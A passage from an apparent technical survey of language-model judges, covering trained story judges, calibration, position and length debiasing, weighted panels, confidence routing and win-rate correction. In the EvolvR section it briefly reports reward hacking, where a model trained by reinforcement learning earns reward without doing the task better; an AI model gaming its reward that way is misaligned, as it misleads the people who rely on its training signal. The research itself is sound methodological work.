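| StoryReward-Qwen | Trained on stories | 75.0% | 90% |

Xia and colleagues call GPT-4o's score far from good enough for practical use, but 66.3% would be equivalent to about 86% on pairs.

Several earlier reward models scored below 25%. QRM was almost eight standard errors below chance, so something in the stories must have led it away from the preferred one. Part of the explanation is that existing models did much worse when the preferred story was by a person and the others were by language models. Developers had trained these models for general use, and that training evidently didn't carry over to stories.

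Xia and colleagues trained StoryReward on about 100,000 pairs. In about 30,000 of them, the preferred story was written by a person and the other was a language model's deliberately flawed rewrite. About 10,000 compared two machine-written continuations, one of them written with access to the human original. Another 6,000 compared human stories by how many readers they had attracted. In the rest, more than half the total, a language model chose the better of two machine-written stories.

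Training raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 21.5 points and the Llama model's by 37.1. The trained Llama model scored below GPT-4o and Grok 3, although the paper reports that both trained models had the best results. Both models were trained on the same data, so the 13.6-point gap between them probably comes mostly from their base models.

Some of the gain may also come from similarities between the training data and the test. When the preferred story in a StoryRMB item is human-written, the others are machine-written. A model that had learned from 30,000 rewrites to recognize human writing could get those items right without judging which story was better. The training and test labels are also similar. Four language models first ranked the benchmark's stories, and people then checked those rankings or, where the models disagreed strongly, replaced them.

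A second experiment avoids much of this problem because one language model wrote all the stories, so recognizing human writing couldn't help. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, people ranked them, and different reward models each picked one as the best. When StoryReward was compared with another reward model, its pick was the lower-ranked one less than 30% of the time. The experiment only compared reward models with each other, so it doesn't show that StoryReward picks better stories than a strong prompted judge.

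### EvolvR

Human scores for stories are more common than good written explanations of those scores, so *EvolvR* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) had a model write the explanations. The model received two stories with their human scores and had to explain the scores from several points of view, such as an academic's or a sharp-tongued critic's.

The researchers then removed any explanations whose stated scores didn't match the human ones, and had the model improve the wording of the rest. Next they swapped in scores that contradicted each explanation, and kept the explanation only if the model detected the contradiction. Finally, they checked that the model, given the explanation, rated the human scores as the most likely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining explanations to compare two stories and score both.

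On HANNA, a set of stories with human ratings, training raised the model's Kendall's tau from 0.134 to 0.543. Ignoring ties, this means it ordered 77% of pairs as people did, up from 57%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best prompted model, reached 0.404, or 70% of pairs. Without the variety of viewpoints and the filters, the trained model still reached 0.501, or 75%, so most of the gain came from training on explained human scores. The viewpoints and filters added about two percentage points.

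Training on pairs also worked better than training on one story at a time, which gave a tau of 0.438. Pairs were also better for the other four base models tested. Reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 0.134 to 0.152. Wang, Hou and colleagues blame reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn reward without doing the task better.

The gain mostly disappeared on OpenMEVA, which wasn't in the training data. Training raised the model's tau there from 0.098 to 0.188, or from about 55% of pairs ordered correctly to about 59%. In Chen and colleagues' early study, ChatGPT reached 0.362 by scoring stories without any training as a judge, but the study used a different, smaller sample from OpenMEVA, so the comparison is loose. Wang, Hou and colleagues point out that OpenMEVA has one overall rating per story, while their model had learned to rate separate qualities.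 Even so, someone who wants to judge new kinds of stories should expect results closer to 59% than to 77%.

### Newer responses and new questions

A judge trained on responses from one generation of models will soon have to judge responses from the next. Singh, Xu and colleagues studied this with mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They divided the models that wrote the responses into an older, weaker group that solved 17% to 26% of the problems and a newer, stronger group that solved 42% to 50%. Every pair had one correct and one wrong response from the same model.

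They trained three judges on 70,000 pairs from one group or the other, with GPT-4o as the teacher. The table shows both-order accuracy on the newer responses for judges trained with both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Untrained, new questions | Trained on older responses, new questions | Trained on newer responses, new questions | Trained on newer responses, familiar questions |
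|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 65.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.1% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.0% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 81.3% |

Singh, Xu and colleagues emphasize that judges trained on older responses did worse on newer ones, and that retraining always helped. But training on older responses still raised accuracy by 24 to 28 points over the untrained models, which is 76% to 87% of the gain from up-to-date training.

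The researchers measure how well a judge handles newer responses by subtracting its accuracy on older responses from its accuracy on newer ones. This overstates the problem, because the newer responses were harder for untrained models too. The untrained Llama and Ministral models lost 3.0 and 4.7 points between the two sets, while their trained versions lost 3.2 and 3.5. Only Mistral lost clearly more after training (6.2 points against 2.7). The gain from retraining, 4 to 8 points, is a better measure of how outdated a judge has become.

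Judges trained on newer responses lose little accuracy on older ones. They scored between 2.9 points lower and 2.1 points higher on the older responses than judges trained on those responses. It isn't clear whether a short update can replace training from scratch. Singh, Xu and colleagues report that a short update nearly closed the gap for Ministral and Mistral, but in their table of raw scores it closed almost none of the gap for either model.

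Two of the three judges gained more from familiar questions than from up-to-date responses. Accuracy was 6 to 10 points higher in the last column of the table, which uses questions from the training set with new responses. A benchmark will therefore overstate a judge's accuracy if its questions are in the judge's training data, even if none of its responses are.

Part of the improvement in this study may come from consistency. Training that only taught a judge to make the same choice in both orders could raise its score from 25% to 50%. If a judge is right in both orders on a fraction c of pairs, at most (1 + c)/2 of its single verdicts can be right. For the untrained Mistral that limit is 69.0%, and the trained version scored 71.1% with both orders required, so its single verdicts must have improved. For Llama and Ministral, the limits are 63.9% and 64.6%, which are above their trained scores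 on new questions, so the published figures don't show how much of these two models' gains came from recognizing correct answers.

### Trained judges for general use

Early fine-tuned judges did poorly outside their training tasks. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) compares judges of different designs trained on the same data, and finds that their verdicts resembled each other's much more than they resembled GPT-4's. The paper concludes that a judge trained on a single task becomes a classifier for that task and can't replace GPT-4 in general. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about most specialized judges after tests that included Prometheus 2. Both conclusions fit the low scores of the older fine-tuned judges on JudgeBench.

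One remedy is much broader training. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained two judges, called FARE, on 2.5 million examples. A third were pairwise comparisons, and the rest covered tasks such as finding the faulty step in a solution or checking an answer against a reference. Some examples came from existing human and model judgments. The researchers made others by inserting errors into correct work or by collecting responses from 12 models and marking them automatically.

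One training method is halfway between imitation and reinforcement learning. The judge attempts each example four times, and the researchers keep one correct attempt at random, or discard the example if none is correct. They then fine-tune the judge on the attempts they kept and repeat the process with the improved judge and new examples.

FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The table compares FARE-20B with that model, with a larger one from the same family, and with GPT-5.

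| Test | Chance level | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 25% | 59.4% | 64.3% | 70.3% | 84.9% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 25% | 50.5% | 57.1% | 58.3% | 79.6% |
| PPE Correctness | 50% | 71.7% | 74.4% | 77.8% | 87.0% |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 89.9% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 93.8% |
| When2Call | 25% | 61.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 75.8% |

On the first four tests, training closed only 15% to 23% of the gap between gpt-oss-20B and GPT-5. The larger untrained model did better than FARE-20B on all four. On JudgeBench, the improvement was 17 of 350 pairs.

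When2Call, which tests judgments about a model's use of software tools, is the exception. Training added 15 points, and FARE-20B slightly outscored GPT-5. The training data included tool-use examples that the researchers made by inserting errors into correct requests. They could target tool-use judgments directly, while solving harder reasoning problems depends more on the model itself.

The smaller judge, FARE-8B, scored about a point lower than the standard Qwen3-8B on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench, but higher on the other three tests. Training on even 2.5 million examples doesn't guarantee that a specialized judge will beat a prompted model of the same size.

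### Where the gains come from

Comparing a new trained judge with an older one mixes the effect of training with progress in the underlying models. FARE-20B scored 90.5% on RM-Bench, ahead of J1-70B, an older and larger trained judge, at 82.7%. But FARE-20B's base model, gpt-oss-20B, scored 89.9% before any judge training, which accounts for more than 90% of that lead. On JudgeBench, gpt-oss-20B was within a point of J1-70B without judge training.

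For the same reason, a trained judge's lead over prompted models can disappear when better models come out. The best prompted judge in the LitBench comparison was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and those in StoryRMB were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. All four are now at least a generation old. On JudgeBench, Li and colleagues measured 86.8% both-order accuracy for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2026, more than 22 points above FARE-20B.

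More computation when judging can also raise a score. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues took the majority of 32 verdicts from each trained judge on each pair. On PPE Correctness, this raised J1-70B from 72.8% to 73.6%. It raised FARE-20B by up to 3.3 points on one part of the test but lowered it from 59.3% to 57.3% on the coding part. These changes are about as large as the 2.7 points that FARE-20B gained from training on the same benchmark, so a fair comparison has to give each judge the same number of attempts.

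Longer reasoning helps most when the question has an answer to work out, as it did for o3-mini on JudgeBench. Training a judge to imitate examples seems to help less on such questions. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) reports that the study behind a judge called JudgeLRM found smaller gains from supervised fine-tuning in subjects that demanded more reasoning.

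Trained judges tend to score highest on tests that closely match their training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B scored 90.0% and 94.8% on pairs from the same domain as their training data. Versions that reasoned first scored higher. The correct labels were another model judge's verdicts, so these scores measure how well a small model can learn to reproduce that judge's preferences, not how often that judge is right.

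### When a trained judge is worth having

Training a judge makes most sense when there are many similar judgments to make, prompted models do poorly at them, and good labels are available, as with story preferences. There is less to gain where prompted models already do well. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), five recent models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 92% to 93% on RewardBench before any steering, but only 62% to 64% on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses. HH-RLHF leaves more room for improvement through training, though noisy labels may limit how much any judge can improve.

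Cost is another reason to train a judge. LitBench's verdict-only judges were about as accurate with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters as with 7 or 8 billion, and training took at most about a day on eight GPUs. A company comparing millions of stories might accept a small judge even if a frontier model were slightly better. In the 2026 post-training study, pairwise judging took about six times as long as pointwise scoring when the researchers used their judges to train other models.

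Further training can also adapt a general judge to a narrow task. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues trained FARE-20B on another 15,000 coding pairs and tested how well it compared software test cases. It scored 22 points higher than gpt-oss-20B. About half of the gain came from the original training and half from the extra pairs. The researchers also describe the gain as 65%, which implies scores of roughly 34% for gpt-oss-20B and 56% for the further-trained judge, on a test where chance is 25%. gpt-oss-120B scored 32%.

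For difficult questions with checkable answers, or for a changing mixture of tasks, a strong prompted model is usually the better choice. Before relying on a trained judge, a developer should compare it with its own base model and the best affordable prompted model, using the same scoring rule and recent pairs from the intended task, including questions that were not in the training data. LitBench's scalar model, for example, judged Reddit stories very well, but that result overstated how well it judges other writing.

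## Calibrating and combining verdicts

A researcher who can't retrain a judge can still adjust its outputs, for three purposes that are easy to confuse. The first is to remove a known bias, such as a preference for whichever response comes first. The second is to calibrate the judge's probabilities, so that verdicts with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The third is to correct an aggregate, such as the share of prompts on which one system beats another, even if many single verdicts stay wrong.

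A judge can achieve one aim without achieving the others. A judge that gives every pair a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated on a test with shuffled responses, but its verdicts don't help identify the better response. A judge that is wrong on 20% of pairs still gets the win rate right for two evenly matched systems if its errors favor each system equally often.

### Why rescaling changes no verdict

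Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides a judge's log-odds by a constant T. A probability p becomes

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

With T = 2, 90% becomes 75% and 60% becomes 55%, while 50% stays the same. No probability crosses 50%, so the verdicts and their accuracy don't change. But if a judge is right 54% of the time and reports 90% confidence, a larger T can lower its confidence to 54%, which helps people decide how far to trust it.

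By contrast, if a judge gives the first of two equally good responses a 70% probability of being better, raising the threshold so that the first wins only above 70% will change some verdicts and probably improve them.

Rescaling can also change the winner when several judges vote. Suppose one judge's log-odds for response A are 1 and another's are −2. Their mean is −0.5, so B wins. If the second judge is overconfident and calibration divides its log-odds by 4, the mean becomes 0.25 and A wins, although neither judge's verdict has changed.

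Calibrating scores also has limits. Liu, Zhou and colleagues adjusted models' ratings so that each score was about as common as it was among human ratings. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on HANNA's stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval's summaries. They conclude that the models mainly apply different standards from people, which adjusting the overall distribution of scores cannot fix.

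### Averaging over both orders

In the log-odds model of position bias, the judge's log-odds of choosing the better response are d + b in one order and d − b in the other, where d is its preference for the better response and b is the position bias. Averaging the two log-odds cancels b and leaves d.

If d = 0.5 and b = 2, the judge gives the better response a probability of 92% when it comes first and 18% when it comes second, so both verdicts favor the first position. The log-odds are 2.5 and −1.5. Their mean is 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability for the better response, so the combined verdict is correct even though the two separate verdicts contradict each other.

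Averaging the probabilities instead gives 55%. In this model the two averages always pick the same response, but they can differ when a researcher turns many comparisons into a ranking. Cai and colleagues show that averaged probabilities generally don't fit a Bradley-Terry model. For example, if A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 4. With b = 2, the averaged probabilities correspond to leads of 1.05, 1.05 and 2.74, and no set of strengths fits all three.

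If the researcher can see only verdicts, the same pair shows up as a contradiction that doesn't indicate which response is better. Swapping the response order on many other pairs can still reveal how biased the judge is, but it can't recover the lost preference on this pair.

More votes in one order don't help either. With d = 0.5 and b = 2, a single vote in a random order is right 55% of the time. The majority of 11 independent votes, all in the same random order, is right only 50% of the time, because it almost always picks the response shown first. Splitting 100 votes evenly between the two orders would pick the better response about 95% of the time. This works only if the verdicts vary at random, since a perfectly repeatable judge would pick the first response every time in both orders, and the votes would tie.

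The gain in practice depends on the judge. Liu, Zhou and colleagues averaged probabilities over both orders when ranking SummEval summaries by coherence. Mistral 7B's Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.256 to 0.329, but GPT-3.5's rose only from 0.368 to 0.385 and Llama-2 7B's from 0.156 to 0.162. The researchers suspect GPT-3.5 gained little because most of its probabilities were extreme.

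Averaging can't create a preference where d is zero. In *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging*, Li, Peng and Xu (2026) tested PriDe and CalibraEval, two methods that adjust probabilities to counter judges' biases. On 246 JudgeBench pairs, where chance was 50%, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.6% with plain judging in both orders, 50.4% with PriDe and 48.4% with CalibraEval. The standard error is about three points, so all three results are consistent with guessing.

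Working through the problems helped Qwen3 8B more than adjusting its verdicts did. It scored 58.5% with plain judging and slightly less with either adjustment method. It scored 70.7% when it solved each problem without seeing the responses, then checked each response separately against its solution. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning it scored 66.7%, and the difference between those last two results could be due to chance.

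### Which biases can be found without labels

Swapping the order of two responses corrects for position bias because the same response can appear in either place. Length bias is harder to correct because a response normally has only one length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't separate a judge's preference for length from real quality.

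Their model adds a bonus c for each unit of some feature x, such as length, to a response's quality θ. The log-odds that response i beats response j are

θ_i − θ_j + c(x_i − x_j) + κ,

where κ is the preference for the first position. Now add any number δ times x to every response's quality, and subtract δ from c. All the log-odds stay the same. If a long response leads a short one by 1.5, it may be 1.5 better, or 0.5 better with a length bonus of 1. It may even be 0.5 worse with a bonus of 2. All three explanations predict identical verdicts.

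More data can't determine the value of c. The researchers fitted the model to 48 sets of real comparisons from four judges, and changing c made no difference to the fit, even for the largest sets, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

Software that fits such a model will still report a value for c, but that value comes from an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. To test what follows from this assumption, Xu, Zeng and colleagues made it hold by building answers from true and false statements and adding empty elaboration to some of them at random. Each of 15 judges compared 30 answers, and the score was the share of the five best answers that were ranked in the top five. Guessing would score 17%.

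| Judge | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 12% | 8% |

The correction helped judges that could recognize good answers but also favored elaboration. It did not improve the strongest judges, or DeepSeek-Coder, whose verdicts had almost no useful signal to begin with. Some of these results come from only a few sets of answers, and the gain was statistically significant only for Llama and one other judge. A simpler method that subtracts the effect of length from the finished scores did equally well on average.

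These answers also help separate length from content. With the content held equal, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer every time but penalized obvious padding, so its choices followed the appearance of substance rather than the number of words.

The assumption can fail on real texts. In SummEval, longer summaries tend to have higher human ratings, and the correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and the feature passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup.

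A researcher can avoid this problem in two ways. One is to write the same content at two lengths, so that quality cancels out and the comparison measures c directly. The other is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In 6,000 trials with ten labels, this check never applied a harmful correction, but even with 40 labels, it applied a helpful one only 59% of the time.

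Similarly, Zhang and colleagues prove that it's impossible to tell from forced choices how often two responses are equally good. If half the raters pick A and half pick B, they may disagree strongly, or they may all see no difference and guess, and only a tie option can separate the two cases.

### Comparisons inside a search

PairS is the ranking method behind Llama-2's improvement when it compared summaries instead of scoring them. It adapts an ordinary sorting procedure, splitting the texts into small groups, sorting each group, then merging the sorted lists by repeatedly comparing the best remaining text from each. Sorting 16 summaries this way takes at most 49 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120.

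One bad verdict can misplace several texts, so a second version of PairS keeps both continuations of a ranking when the judge's probability is close to 50%. It scores each partial ranking by multiplying the probabilities that each text beats the next one down, and drops the least likely rankings as it goes.

The method needs probabilities, and it assumes that preferences are mostly transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C). Compared with direct scoring, it raised GPT-4-turbo's Spearman correlation on SummEval coherence from 0.44 to 0.53, and GPT-3.5's from 0.32 to 0.42. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that the simple version needed about 30% as many comparisons as Elo ratings to rank equally well.

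PairS did worse on factual consistency, where Mistral 7B's correlation with human ratings was 0.30, compared with 0.37 for direct scoring. Human raters had given 86.7% of the summaries the top score, so in most pairs neither summary was better.

PairS helps little when a judge's comparisons are as uninformative as its scores. Llama-2's correlation on SummEval coherence was 0.12 with scoring and only 0.17 with PairS. All these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current models.

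### Learning from a few human comparisons

A judge's preferences may differ from people's even after its position bias is removed. DIAL handles the two problems separately. It estimates each judge's position bias and scores for the competing systems, and extracts the ranking that the judges share. It then uses human comparisons to fit that ranking to people's preferences.

Using the judges' scores can reduce the human data needed because it leaves fewer numbers to estimate. Ranking N systems from n human comparisons alone means estimating N − 1 numbers, and sampling error adds about (N − 1)/(2n) to the prediction loss. If human preferences follow the judges' shared scores up to a scale factor, only that factor has to be estimated, and the added loss is about 1/(2n). With 20 systems, the added loss is 19 times smaller than with human comparisons alone.

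If people and judges differ, the mismatch adds its own loss Δ, which doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. By Cai and colleagues' formula, relying on the judges is better as long as

nΔ < (N − 2)/2.

With 20 systems and Δ = 0.01, human comparisons alone become the better choice after about 900.

One version of DIAL fixes the shared ranking in advance and uses human labels only to fit a scale factor. Unless that factor is negative, the labels change how confident the predictions are but not which system comes first. This explains why, with only 2,000 verdicts from the judges, this version's agreement with people stayed nearly flat as human labels increased. A second version also lets the human labels revise the shared ranking, and its agreement kept improving.

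Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, using more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges. When they showed nearly all pairs in one order and added eight artificial judges whose verdicts depended only on position, DIAL's predictions stayed stable, while those of a method that ignored order got much worse.

For 20 systems on Chatbot Arena, DIAL agreed well with held-out human rankings even with few human labels. With fewer than 800 human comparisons, a ranking from those alone sometimes failed altogether, because a system that wins every comparison has no finite strength under the Bradley-Terry model. Above 800, a rival method that also combines judges with human labels improved Kendall's tau by only 0.017 to 0.056 over human labels alone, which means it put about two to five more of the 190 pairs of systems in the right order. DIAL's tau stayed within 0.013 of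 the rival method's.

If the judges carry no signal, the flexible version can limit the harm by shifting its weight to the human data.

### When people disagree with each other

DIAL treats people as one group, whereas BayesJudge, from Zhang and colleagues, estimates a separate table of error rates for each human rater and a position bias for each model judge. It updates these estimates as verdicts arrive, and calculates the probability that A is better, that B is better, or that the pair is tied. It needs the model's verdicts on each pair in both orders, a tie option, and several raters who each label many pairs.

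On 1,000 simulated pairs, the method estimated a bias near zero for an unbiased judge and a large bias for a judge built to prefer the first position. The estimate of position bias accounted for most of the improvement in the method's predictions, and the raters' error rates added little.

The test on SummEval was less one-sided. The researchers hid one rater's labels and predicted them from the other raters and GPT-4o-mini. With three possible labels, random guessing would score 33.3%.

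| Evidence used | Accuracy for 3 experts | Accuracy for 5 crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Other people only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding the model raised accuracy for experts by almost 22 points and lowered it for crowdworkers by almost 27. With every rater weighted equally, average accuracy fell from about 59% to 51%. The combination is therefore an improvement only if the goal is to match expert opinion, and the verdicts can't be used to decide whose opinion should count. If a judge has no signal, the best BayesJudge could do is give its verdicts no weight.

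### Panels that weight their judges

With several judges, a researcher can give more weight to the reliable ones. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do this without human labels. Their method, BT-sigma, extends the Bradley-Terry model so that judge k prefers item i to item j with probability

s((θ_i − θ_j)/σ_k),

where s is the logistic function. A judge with a small σ responds sharply to differences in strength. A judge with a large σ gives probabilities near 50% or contradicts the overall ranking, so it has less influence. The method estimates all the strengths and σ values together. It needs probabilities from every judge, which limits it mostly to open-weight models.

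On SummEval, combining the verdicts of eight small judges gave an average Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.452 with simple averaging, 0.494 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 0.505 with BT-sigma. Calibrating each judge with human labels gave 0.502, so BT-sigma did as well without them. But the best single judge, Gemma-2 9B, reached 0.504, so the main benefit of using a panel was that the researchers didn't need to know which judge was best.

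BT-sigma measures consistency more than accuracy. Its estimate of a judge's reliability correlated at 0.90 with how rarely the judge's preferences formed cycles, and at 0.72 with the judge's agreement with people. It will therefore give little weight to a judge that guesses, but it can give a lot to one that is consistently biased. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the judges share a bias, the combined ranking may keep it.

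### Why nine judges can be worth two

Shared errors are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, ρ was 0.44, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.52, or about two. However many judges with that correlation a researcher added, the total could never exceed 1/0.44, or 2.3.

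The majority vote was right on 92.7% of those pairs. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 99.5%. The best single judge scored 95.5%, but identifying it required the correct labels. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy left the panel at 92.7%.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more alike. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the test's 1,000 items, and their shared answer was wrong on 9.1% of those 319. In some of these cases the label may be contestable, since a wrong label makes all good judges appear to err together. But even on items where people largely agreed, the panel was worth fewer than three independent judges.

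*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem. Its ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of about 0.21 and together gave as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Treating their votes as independent would make a confidence interval about 40% too narrow. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, so using different models did make the errors somewhat more independent.

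A panel can still beat its average member, and it protects against relying on a single very bad judge. But if all its members guess independently, their majority vote is no better than chance.

### Accepting some verdicts and passing on the rest

Another approach is to find the verdicts likely to be wrong and have a different judge redo them. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial judge called JEV that returns a verdict and its probability without any text. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, against about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. Their system accepts JEV's verdict if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise uses GPT-6's.

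The researchers fixed the threshold in advance and tested the system on 1,610 new pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. It sent 31% of them to GPT-6, scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On JudgeBench, where JEV trailed GPT-6 by 12 points, the system sent 65% of pairs to GPT-6 and closed 94% of the gap. On two new sets of pairs with checkable answers, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but had to send it 74% of the pairs, and saved only a quarter of the cost.

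The method needs a better judge to send pairs to, and confidence that is higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated, because temperature scaling doesn't change how a judge ranks pairs by confidence. A researcher who adjusts the threshold to match will send exactly the same pairs to the better judge. Choosing the threshold on local data does matter. With about 100 labeled pairs, taking the threshold that looked best had about a 45% chance of losing more than two points of accuracy, and a more cautious rule cut that chance to about 5%.

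Confidence predicted accuracy less well on pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. On long prose with no reference text, every language model tested scored near chance but was still confident. A confidence threshold doesn't help when a judge can't tell which answer is better, because a high threshold accepts none of its verdicts and so saves nothing, while a low one accepts guesses.

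Disagreement within a panel can serve a similar purpose. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) give each panel verdict a risk score without using labels. The score rises when the predicted preference is close to 50%, when a judge's answer differs from what the other judges' answers predict, and when a new order or rubric changes the result.

On Chatbot Arena, a panel of 17 judges disagreed with the human choice on 34.3% of pairs. In the half with the lowest risk scores, the rate was 19.5%, compared with 22% to 25% when the half was chosen by any of four simpler measures. The panel therefore disagreed with the human choice on about 49% of the riskier half, which is about what guessing would produce. A developer can use the score to decide which pairs people should review, although it doesn't correct the panel's verdicts.

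### Correcting a win rate

Sometimes only the overall win rate matters. Suppose system A truly wins 70% of its comparisons and a judge is right 80% of the time, whichever system is better. Its verdicts will then give A a win rate of about 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. Collecting more verdicts makes that figure more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 70%.

A small human sample can correct it. Cai and colleagues mention several methods that combine many automatic labels with a few human ones to estimate win rates, benchmark scores and measures of ranking quality. A standard form of the idea is

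estimate = h + λ(J − j),

where h is the human win rate on the labeled pairs, j is the judge's win rate on those same pairs, and J is the judge's win rate on a much larger set. With λ = 1, h = 71%, j = 63% and J = 62%, the estimate is 70%. The labeled pairs must be a random sample of the whole set. If a developer sends people only the hard pairs, the correction will be wrong for the easy ones.

How much the judge adds depends on its accuracy. The table shows the standard error of the estimate, in percentage points, for 200 human labels and 10,000 additional judge verdicts when the true win rate is 70%. The last column uses the value of λ that gives the smallest error.

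| Judge's accuracy | Human labels alone | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A judge that guesses makes the estimate worse if λ is fixed at 1. The best λ for such a judge is 0, which means ignoring its verdicts. Even a judge with 80% accuracy helps only moderately, making an estimate from 200 human labels as precise as one from about 290 human labels alone. In practice, researchers must estimate λ from the same small sample, so the real gain will be a little smaller.

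Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers often face this limit when they test their strongest new model, because no better judge exists yet.

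## What unreliable verdicts do to rankings

A ranking of systems combines hundreds or thousands of a judge's verdicts, so a single wrong one rarely matters. The errors cancel out only if they affect all the systems equally.

### Errors that fall equally on both systems

Suppose system A gives the better response on a share w of prompts. A judge that can't call ties is right with probability a, whichever system is better. On average, A's observed win rate is

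0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5).

A judge that is right more than half the time shrinks A's lead but doesn't reverse it. It multiplies the lead by 2a − 1, where a is the judge's accuracy. If A truly wins 60% of prompts, a judge with 85% accuracy gives it 57%, and a judge with 55% accuracy gives it 51%.

A smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a lead at the 5% significance level (two-sided) requires about 1.96 divided by the square of the observed lead. An imperfect judge with accuracy a therefore multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1/(2a − 1)².

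| Judge's accuracy | Comparisons needed, true win rate 60% | Comparisons needed, true win rate 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 200 | 4,900 |
| 85% | 400 | 10,000 |
| 70% | 1,200 | 30,600 |
| 55% | 19,600 | 490,000 |

Each comparison needs a different prompt, because a judge given the same prompt again tends to repeat its error. Arena-Hard-v2.0, a popular test set, has 750 prompts, which is enough to detect a true win rate of 60% with a judge that is right 85% of the time, but not with one that is right 70% of the time.

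### Errors that favor one system

Now suppose the judge's accuracy is a + d when A's response is better and a − d when B's is. The observed win rate becomes

0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5) + d.

More comparisons don't remove the error that arises when a judge is more accurate on the prompts one system wins than on those the other wins. If system A is truly better than system B on 60% of prompts and the judge is right 80% of the time whichever system is better, A appears to win 56%. If the judge is instead right on 70% of the prompts A wins and 90% of the prompts B wins, A appears to win only 46%. After 2,500 comparisons, that result would be four standard errors below 50%, and a researcher would confidently choose the wrong system.

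A judge's preference for its own model family has this effect, and so does a preference for long answers when one system writes longer ones. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found a strong preference for elaborate answers in cheap judges and none in frontier ones, so researchers have to test each judge for it.

### Which pairs the judge gets wrong

In a ranking of many items, some errors do more damage than others. Brocai and Becker argue that order flip rates and agreement rates are misleading measures of a judge because they count every pair equally.

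In the Bradley-Terry model, if two items differ in strength by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by Δ. Reversing a verdict on a pair with a gap of 3 changes the log-likelihood 15 times as much as reversing one on a pair with a gap of 0.2. Judges contradict themselves mostly on close pairs, where the model predicts nearly random verdicts.

When ten texts are ranked by their number of wins, a judge that is right on 40 of the 45 pairs can produce different rankings depending on which five it gets wrong. If it reverses first and second place, third and fourth, and so on, each text moves by one place, and the Spearman correlation with the true ranking is 0.94. If it instead makes the best text lose to the five worst, that text falls from first to about sixth, and the correlation is 0.78.

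Brocai and Becker simulated this on a larger scale. All their simulated judges agreed with a simulated human on exactly 60% of pairs, but their disagreements fell on different pairs. The correlation with the true ranking dropped sharply as more of the disagreements fell on distant pairs. The differences were smaller when judges guessed on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing, and when overall agreement was higher.

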